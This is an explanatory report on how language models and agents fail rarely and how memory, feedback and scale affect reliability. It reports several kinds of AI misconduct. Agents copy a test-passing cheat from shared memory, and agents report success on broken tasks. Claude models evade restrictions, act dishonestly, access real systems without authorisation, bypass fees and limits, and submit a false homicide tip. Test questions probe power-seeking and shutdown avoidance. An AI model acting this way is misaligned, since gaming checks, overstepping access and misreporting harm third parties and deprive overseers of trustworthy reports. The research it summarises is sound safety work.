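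Teaching a language model new facts can make it forget many old ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and measured how far its score on other factual questions fell. Training all the weights reduced the score by 89%, and training LoRA, a widely used type of small add-on module, reduced it by 71%. The score fell only 11% when they updated just a few weights in special memory layers, chosen because the new facts used them much more than other text did. The model learned the new facts equally well. Adding a small module therefore gives little protection by itself, and the amount of forgetting depends heavily on which weights an update changes.

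Amin and colleagues used a simpler defence. They started each round of training from the original pre-trained model and used all the data collected so far for the task, which helped avoid gradual drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same with humanoid robots for shops. Amin and colleagues also tried a standard method with a tight limit on how much each update could change the model, which kept training stable, but the robot did not perform well.

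Restarting takes more computing than a small adjustment to the latest version, so it is harder to do every two hours. Replay can also miss rare cases. If a company has five rope clips and replays a random 1% of its old data, it has a 95% chance of replaying none of them. Engineers have to include such clips deliberately, or the next update may undo the fix.

### Writing a lesson down

External memory avoids this kind of forgetting because the weights never change. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes a few short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

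Suppose a shop assistant asks an agent for a customer's first order, and the agent reports the oldest one on the first page of results. The lesson might be to check how the list is sorted and look at every page. The agent may then use this lesson when somebody asks for the customer's most expensive order.

Lessons from failures also help. On a set of online shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues' agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The judge was right in only 72.7% of cases, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results.

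Two other systems keep a single growing document instead of searching through separate lessons. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise its notes after each question. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores the notes as separate entries and counts how often each has helped or done harm. The table lists near-identical tasks first and tasks on unfamiliar kinds of website last.

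| Memory system and model | Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzles) | 10% | 99% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Game of 24 | 12% | 14% |
| Agentic Context Engineering, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps) | 42.4% | 56.1% |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena (tasks on websites) | 46.7% | 53.9% |
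| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mind2Web (unfamiliar kinds of website) | 1.4% | 1.7% |

In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o found early on that a short program could try every combination, saved the program and used it for almost all the remaining puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program, so its notes never contained one. This kind of memory can only preserve what the model discovers. The gains are much smaller when tasks differ more. All these models are from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may benefit by different amounts.

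How much the notes help also depends on the quality of the feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on labelling items in financial documents, where the model scored 70.7% without notes. With notes, the score rose to 76.7% when the model was given the correct answer after each question, but fell to 67.3% when it had to judge its own answers, probably because wrong lessons got into the notes.

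A model that keeps notes can also lose information when it rewrites them. In one test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and was 66.7% accurate. At the next step it rewrote them as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding and editing individual entries instead of rewriting the whole document.

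### How many failures a lesson prevents

A stored lesson prevents a repeat only if the system recognises the new case as similar and applies the lesson correctly. If it recognises 80% of repeats and applies the lesson correctly in 90% of those, the lesson prevents

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of the repeats. The other 28% still fail, and the lesson may also cause failures in cases that only look similar. If the rare case makes up a share p of all tasks, and the lesson spoils a share f of the others, the net number of failures prevented per task is

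0.72p − (1 − p)f

Suppose the rare case occurs once in 10,000 tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it occurs ten times and the lesson prevents 7.2 failures. If the lesson causes one in 20,000 of the other tasks to fail, it adds about five failures, for a net reduction of about 2.2. If it causes one in 10,000 to fail, it adds about ten, which is more than it prevents. Lessons for rarer failures therefore have to be matched to tasks more precisely to produce a net benefit.

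*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) measured this kind of harm. In one example, a user asks a database for people aged at least 18, and the agent wrongly searches for ages above 18. The correction is to include 18. A later request for people strictly above 18 looks almost the same, but applying the correction to it would introduce an error.

On look-alike tasks of this kind, the harmful-use rate was 27.6% for ReasoningBank's lessons and 11.8% for CounterMem, Pu and colleagues' own system. CounterMem tests each correction before storing it and records the conditions under which it applies. Without the recorded conditions, its rate rose to 34.2%. If these rates are the chance of spoiling a look-alike task, a lesson that prevents 72% of repeats does more harm than good when there are more than about six look-alikes per true repeat with CounterMem, or about 2.6 with ReasoningBank. It is hard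 to stay below these limits for a hazard like a rope across a street, because overhead cables and shadows are far more common.

CounterMem also works only if the system can return to the moment of the mistake and try something else. That is easy with a database query, but a driverless car could do it only in simulation.

Detailed instructions can be especially harmful when an agent applies them to the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes tasks in a simulated science laboratory where an agent had to find a living thing. Its memory supplied a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved the task. More abstract advice is safer but helps less. Linking procedures with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also brought up a warning about the other, worked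 better and raised the overall laboratory score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found similar problems in coding agents. Some followed irrelevant lessons that looked similar to the task. Others relied too much on a stored checking routine or applied a standard practice where the task required something else. Adding lessons can therefore make an agent worse. In Pu and colleagues' tests, ReasoningBank's score on new tasks rose and then fell as it learned from up to 200 earlier tasks, while the score of their own system, CounterMem, kept rising. The comparison favours CounterMem, but it does show that an agent doesn't always improve as its memory grows.

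### Lessons that go out of date

A correct lesson can also become wrong when the world changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule events in a calendar service that stored participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" without announcing it. It still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored the participants. Agents that had done the task before often kept using the old name, even when they could see the new one, and told the user that the event was ready.

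Some of the changes altered the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, and the documentation did not specify which. Without experience, six models succeeded 63% of the time on these tasks. With up-to-date experience they always succeeded, but with out-of-date experience they succeeded only 23% of the time. More experience made the problem worse in a related test with complete documentation, where success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

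Notes in a memory file still caused failures, though fewer than a full record of the earlier conversation did. Telling the agents that the service had changed barely helped. Asking them to check the stored result after each action raised success from 23% to 69% in the harder tests and from 46% to 91% in the easier ones, though it more than doubled the number of model calls. The services were small and artificial, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The failures would be hard to find in a log because nearly all of them ended with the agent reporting success.

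*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the direction of a control reverses from one level to the next. In all three runs, the agent wrongly kept using the old direction in the next level. In one run, it corrected the direction, then made the same mistake with the corrected direction in the level after that. In the other two, it replaced the fixed direction with a setting it had to supply each time, a lesson that stays valid longer because it doesn't depend on a particular direction.

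### Failures seen once or never

External memory has a clear advantage over weight updates when a system has encountered a failure only once. One example among millions has little effect on the weights, but it is enough to write a lesson. In the tail model, this reduces the number of occurrences needed for a fix from perhaps 100 to one. At α = 2, that would cut the failure rate at a given exposure about tenfold if every lesson worked. If each lesson prevents only 72% of repeats and nobody improves it, the failure rate can't fall below 28% of its starting value.

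Heavy use can partly make up for the weakness of weight updates. With 400 million requests a day, Tab would meet a one-in-a-million situation about 33 times in a two-hour cycle. The other 33 million requests would still dominate the update, but engineers could collect the 33 examples and give them extra weight. A company with 10,000 requests a day would wait more than three months on average to see the situation once.

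Neither weight updates nor external memory can store a lesson about something that has never happened, so any benefit has to come from lessons about other cases. The evidence that such lessons help is mixed. On unfamiliar kinds of website, ReasoningBank raised the share of correct individual steps from 35.0% to 38.1%, but the share of completed tasks only from 1.4% to 1.7%. CounterMem's success rate was 67.4% on new requests in a familiar environment and 52.6% in a new one. General habits such as checking the result probably help most with unseen failures, because they don't depend on having seen the particular problem before.

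### Errors that spread between agents

When many agents share one memory, both useful lessons and bad behaviour can reach all of them at once. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. The weights stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents read.

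When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat made copying less common but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it, even though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. This suggests removing bad examples from a shared memory instead of keeping them with a warning label.

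Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning and 2 cheated after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

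These results probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. Agents had a reason to copy the cheat because it passed a test that every honest solution failed. They would have no such reason to copy a bug that makes code fail. The most similar ordinary mistake is one that looks like a success, such as a calendar entry that is missing its participants.

The spread also depended on the model and on how much the agents passed on. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's short notes, 39% cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads once it has started,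 but not how often it would start in real use.

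## Rare failures in language models: what has been measured

Most public measurements of rare failures in language models come from tests, because companies publish few failure rates from ordinary use. The tests show that developers can remove particular simple-looking failures. They also give a rough estimate of how many rare failures to expect when a model goes from answering thousands of questions to billions. No public study isolates how much deployment itself reduces those failures.

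### Counting failures in free text

Suppose a coding assistant gives 20 answers in each of 1,000 conversations, and in ten of the conversations one answer deletes a file the user wanted to keep. The failure rate is 0.05% per answer but 1% per conversation. Someone deciding whether to use the assistant every day needs the rate per conversation.

A tiny failure rate per output can also mean many failures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of a safety report by Anthropic, reports that the company's monitoring found its Claude Mythos Preview model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. A billion outputs at those rates could include up to 100,000 evaded restrictions and 2,000 clear cases of dishonesty, plus any that the monitoring missed.

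Measuring rare failures also requires deciding which answers count as failures, and the same content can be worded in many ways. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how often a model would reveal how to make dangerous substances. The method that took the least computation was to calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but this misses the same information in other words. Letting the model write freely and searching its answers for a revealing keyword came closer to measuring this, but it required many answers to each query.

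Automatic graders also make mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers are false alarms. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends tying every incident rate to a versioned description of how it was measured, instead of treating it as a property of the model. It also notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. So a count that weights every failure equally could fall while expected harm rises.

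### Letters, decimals and feathers

Miscounting letters is probably language models' best-known failure on a simple-looking task. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

These models needed a method for counting letters more than they needed more data. A model may receive the word DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word, checked each letter and reliably got the count right. Kalai and colleagues assume that its training data was similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Millions more conversations might have taught V3 the answers for more words, but spelling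 out the letters works for any word.

Another famous error, from 2024, was to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The confusion is natural because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 makes the comparison easy, and a model that can use a calculator doesn't have to compare the numbers itself.

Models can fail on everyday questions for a different reason. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong if their training text contains few similar questions. Conversely, a model that has learned "they weigh the same" as the stock answer may repeat it when asked about two pounds of feathers and one pound of lead, a shortcut like the cones in the street closure example.

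A correct answer to a famous question is weak evidence that a failure has been fixed, because the question soon appears in training text together with its answer. Reworded versions are a better test. For letter counting, a short program can generate 10,000 questions about random words and grade the answers without error. If a model got all of them right, the rule for clean records would exclude error rates above 0.03%, whereas ten right answers would exclude only rates above 26%.

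The chatbots that miscounted the Ds date from May 2025 or earlier, so their results don't describe the models of late 2026. Leading models now routinely reason before they answer, which fixed the letter count, and the original questions are probably too easy to reveal much about them. More recently, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) reported that many models still did worse when only the surface wording of a prompt changed. It tested agents on longer tasks rather than puzzles, and today's leading models came out later, so whether they still fail on reworded puzzles is an open question.

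### Larger models and easy questions

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared models within several families as developers made them larger and trained them further to follow instructions. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But even the improved models made some mistakes in every range of easy questions, and people did not reliably spot those mistakes in any range.

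The improved models also declined fewer questions and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. For example, a hypothetical old model might answer 60% of questions correctly, decline 30% and get 10% wrong, while its successor answers 80% correctly, declines none and gets 20% wrong. The successor is more accurate, but a user who trusts every answer would be misled twice as often.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the failures can still happen, but not how often. The models are also all from 2024.

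Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that larger models are generally safer, less sensitive to changes in their input and better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Good calibration partly addresses Zhou and colleagues' worry, because users can check the answers a model is unsure about. However, larger models were often less consistent from one attempt to the next, so errors on easy tasks may become rarer but harder to reproduce.

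### Facts that the training text mentions once

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that base models cannot avoid some hallucinations about arbitrary facts. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to make it a useful assistant. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, cannot be inferred from patterns in other facts.

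The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthday never appeared there. The training text gives the model no way to distinguish each of those people's birthdays from the 364 wrong dates. People who write about birthdays usually give a date, and a model that imitates them will too. It should therefore be wrong about 20% of the time.

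To prove this, Kalai and colleagues turn the text generator into a classifier. They label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold and "error" otherwise, then test these labels on an equal mix of true and false statements. The rate at which the model generates errors must be at least about twice the rate at which the classifier makes mistakes. With birthdays the model has never seen, the classifier can do little better than guess and is wrong about half the time, so nearly everything the model generates about them is wrong. The full result for arbitrary facts is

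error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 20%, W = 364, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the lower limit is 20% − 0.5% − 0.5%, or about 19%. With only a million examples, it drops to about 8%, because the third term is then almost 12%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so for large datasets the lower limit can't be raised much.

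*Innovation* (2026) points out that the guarantee in an earlier version of the theorem can vanish when the training text is very large compared with the number of possible unseen facts. Avoiding this requires an assumption about how probability is spread over the facts. A model can also escape the limit by being badly calibrated in a useful way. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it doesn't imitate the way people write.

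Further training could therefore remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how models are usually tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer would score 1 point, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline, because guessing would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. Cursor's rewards for code suggestions follow the same formula with a threshold of 25%.

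Deployment experience is of limited help with these facts. If thousands of people ask for the birthdays of obscure relatives, the log will contain many questions but few correct answers. The model could still learn from the log which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, and then decline to answer them or search the web. The LifeVal tests suggest that wrong information is still a problem in newer models, although many of those errors may have had other causes.

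### Forecasting failures from a small test

A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a failure. A model's answers to the same query vary, so even a query that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query, or calculate it directly if the output they are testing for is one particular sentence.

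Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to fall roughly as a power of n. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, which is three-quarters of its size. The forecast is based on the assumption that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries.

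| Riskiest query in | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A small risk per query adds up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

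The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the riskiest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

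They also tried the method on system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular application. They generated 100,000 of these and used multiple-choice questions to measure how often the model chose a misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts again beat the simpler method on individual questions, but a model's choice between two options may not reflect what it would do in a real task.

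The experiments covered Claude models from 2024 and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million. The test queries also came from the same source as the simulated deployment, whereas real users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model. For this reason, Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from earlier use. Logs of that use could then help a company measure its model's rare failures before fixing any of them.

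Sampling thousands of answers per query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of answers needed by steering the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. If the steered model writes a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original would write it once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A tester can then estimate a one-in-a-million risk from far fewer than a million answers, provided that the steered model fails in the same ways as the original would.

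### Small errors in long tasks

For AI agents, a small error rate per step becomes a large error rate per task because tasks have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and the agent never recovers from an error, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
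| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Checking and retrying can greatly change these figures. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps, notices 90% of its errors and gets one retry, which also succeeds 99% of the time. Its error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent repeats its mistake in half of the retries, that chance is only 58%. Retrying can't help with a step that the agent cannot undo, such as sending a message to a stranger.

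The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about two and a half hours at 80%, seven minutes at 99% and 42 seconds at 99.9%. The 99% horizon would have to double about six times to reach eight hours. Real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide. If a model always fails 2% of even the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon.

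Repeating a task shows whether a model fails at it occasionally or every time. Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 34%. For an agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never the others, both are 70%. Retrying doesn't help this second agent, which would need a new ability to solve the remaining tasks.

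*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found a clear gap between agents' ability and their reliability, and found that ability has improved much faster. Across attempts at the same task, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but took them in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. The Claw-Eval results for Claude Opus are consistent with these findings. Someone who runs such an agent only once can't tell beforehand whether the attempt will be good.

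### Does more use lead to fewer failures?

To isolate the effect of use, researchers would need to train copies of one model on different amounts of its own logs, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each copy fails on rare cases. No public study has done this. Comparing successive commercial models doesn't isolate this effect, because a new version usually also differs in size, training data and training method.

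The data for such a study exist. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into types. After the fifth turn, 83% of the messages were renewed attempts that contained some feedback. This figure is a poor measure of how often the model failed, because the category includes users who only added a detail to their request, and conversations that go well often end before the fifth turn. Users who believe a wrong answer also have no reason to complain about it.

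Attempts to learn from this feedback have had mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that a model improved more on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, when its training used what users said was wrong rather than only whether they were satisfied. This was not true on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) makes more direct use of users' messages. If a model writes faulty code and the user replies with the error message, the model can often work out which part was wrong. The method uses this hindsight to train the same model to respond better before seeing any reply. The paper reports that models improved from raw conversations alone, without anyone labelling or ranking the answers. Like Cursor's trials, this is evidence that use can improve a model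 in general, but it does not give a rate for rare failures.

One complaint is often too little evidence to justify a lasting change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or may give no reliable reason to change anything. For example, if a user writes "too long" about an email, the model could learn to shorten that email, all emails or every answer. When a failure is rare, there may be no second example to show which lesson is right.

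The volume of use should make up for some of this. According to Jones and colleagues, language models answer billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 1,000 times daily. Even if only one user in 100 noticed it and replied in a way that made the problem clear, the log would gain ten useful examples a day. For popular models, then, the obstacle is more often that nobody has found a failure in the log than that it has not happened yet.

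### Failures that stay in the log

Two Anthropic reports show how long that can take, even for serious failures in a company's own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

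Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was found only in August, when staff were preparing transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The company found the same four cases and no others as serious.

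The failure rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Most of the larger collection came from work in which this failure could hardly have occurred, so the lower rate is weak evidence of what Claude does when it has both a hacking task and an open connection.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) were less severe. Claude models exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

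On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Almost anyone would know not to send the police a made-up tip, even without a specific rule against it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

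Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not noticed it because the website had marked it as spam and never passed it on. The spam filter prevented harm, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to complain about it. In Anthropic's systems, the task may have looked like a success, since the model had chosen a form, filled it in and submitted it.

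Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every one of the reported cases in its tests. This check is useful but easy, like replaying an old driving clip. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, those evaluations can't reveal new failures of this kind on live websites.

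## What carries over from driving to language models

Because there is little direct evidence about language models, people often use the history of driverless cars to forecast how the models will improve. That history is a good guide for AI agents that act without supervision, but a poor one for code that automatic tests can check. For open conversation, forecasts based on it may be too optimistic.

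### The march of nines

Engineers often describe reliability by the number of nines in a success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called progress a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Around 2014, he took a flawless ride in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was very close, but it still took a long time. He expects similarly slow progress in production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, but not in casual programming.

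This rule rests on Karpathy's experience rather than published measurements. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years, but he gave no figures for the work involved.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, describes a much steeper increase in effort. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automatic summary of a 2026 talk, a working demonstration is at most 1% of the work, and each further nine takes about ten times as much effort as the last. According to Antoine Buteau's notes on the talk, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, took about 18 months to meet its first goals of driving 100,000 autonomous miles and completing ten 100-mile routes without human intervention. The first 100 million driverless miles took roughly 15 years. Eighteen months is about a tenth of that time, so the 1% seems to refer to total effort rather than years,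 and neither account gives his basis for the figure.

If the first nine takes one unit of work, five nines take 5 units in total under Karpathy's rule and 11,111 under Dolgov's. In *The March of Nines*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly mentions both rules and calls the equal-work one "workplace folklore".

Both could be partly right if they describe different kinds of work. Finding and fixing the next set of faults may take about the same effort each time, but proving by plain testing that the fixes worked takes ten times as many failure-free trials for each added nine of reliability. By the earlier rule for clean records, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Dolgov emphasizes proof in the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses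 “prescience and patience”* (2025), where he says the real challenge is building confidence that the technology can manage any situation.

The tail model is closer to Dolgov's rule. At α = 2, each additional nine of reliability takes 100 times as much exposure as the one before. Waymo drove its second 100 million driverless miles in about seven months, but in the model that doubling would lower the failure rate by only 29%. Multiplying Waymo's March 2026 fleet of about 3,000 cars by 100 twice would give it 30 million. Exposure is much cheaper to multiply for language models, because another copy needs only computing power.

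Kelly also argues that engineers have to find a new method to reach each additional nine of reliability. Dolgov's examples fit this, since they include fully redundant systems and several layers of fallback. If Kelly is right, a bigger log will help mainly because engineers can use it to find where they need a new method.

### The standard that human drivers set

Another argument for the analogy is based on how rarely people fail at driving. Americans drive about 100 million miles between fatal crashes, which is eight nines of reliability per mile (99.999999%). If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is ten nines per decision, compared with three for a model that gets 99.9% of test questions right. Most AI tests measure average performance, while driving and surgery depend on avoiding very rare disasters, so a model can do extremely well on tests and still be far from replacing a person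 in such jobs.

The argument is right about averages but exaggerates the gap, because only deaths count as human failures while every wrong answer counts against the model. Drivers often miss signs and misjudge distances, usually without harm, because other drivers brake, lanes have spare width and cars protect the people inside. Ten nines is therefore the reliability of the whole road system rather than of a driver's judgement. A fair comparison would give the language model its own safeguards and count only serious harm, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often office workers cause serious harm per decision.

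### Reasons to expect faster progress

Much of the case against the analogy also comes from Dolgov's talk. According to Summify, he named four differences between physical and digital AI: the consequences of errors, the time available to respond, the lack of training data comparable to the internet, and the need for high confidence before launch. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, similarly told Axios that physical AI has no refresh button. A chatbot user can refresh to get another answer. If these differences slowed progress in driving, language models should improve faster.

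Language models have a clear advantage over driving models because they can take longer to respond. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow to control a car directly, so it uses faster models for control and the slower ones only for high-level guidance. A language model writing a report can spend minutes checking a paragraph. Karpathy largely accepted this point and said that digital work is "a million times easier" to change than anything physical.

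#### Broader training data

Patel suggested that driverless cars took so long to develop partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models now get from their training. Putting a model into a new job would then resemble taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted this because language models still have many gaps.

Waymo's experience is a more direct test. Dolgov told John Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, that engineers can take an existing model trained on images and text and retrain it to produce driving paths instead of words. It then drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions, although it is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. Broad training seems to make the first few nines of reliability easy to reach, while the later ones take much more work. But Dolgov gave no failure rates, and Waymo has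 an interest in this view. He also said that general knowledge from such models helps Waymo's cars handle new situations after few or no examples, so stronger models could still make high reliability quicker to reach.

#### Retries and automatic checks

Checks can add nines of reliability without improving the model. Suppose a coding agent gets 10% of its attempts wrong, tests reject 99% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, and the agent tries again until something passes. Only about 0.1% of the accepted programs are then wrong, a gain of two nines. But if a tenth of the wrong attempts have a security hole that no test looks for, and the tests still reject 99% of the others, about 1.2% of the accepted programs are wrong, a gain of only about one nine.

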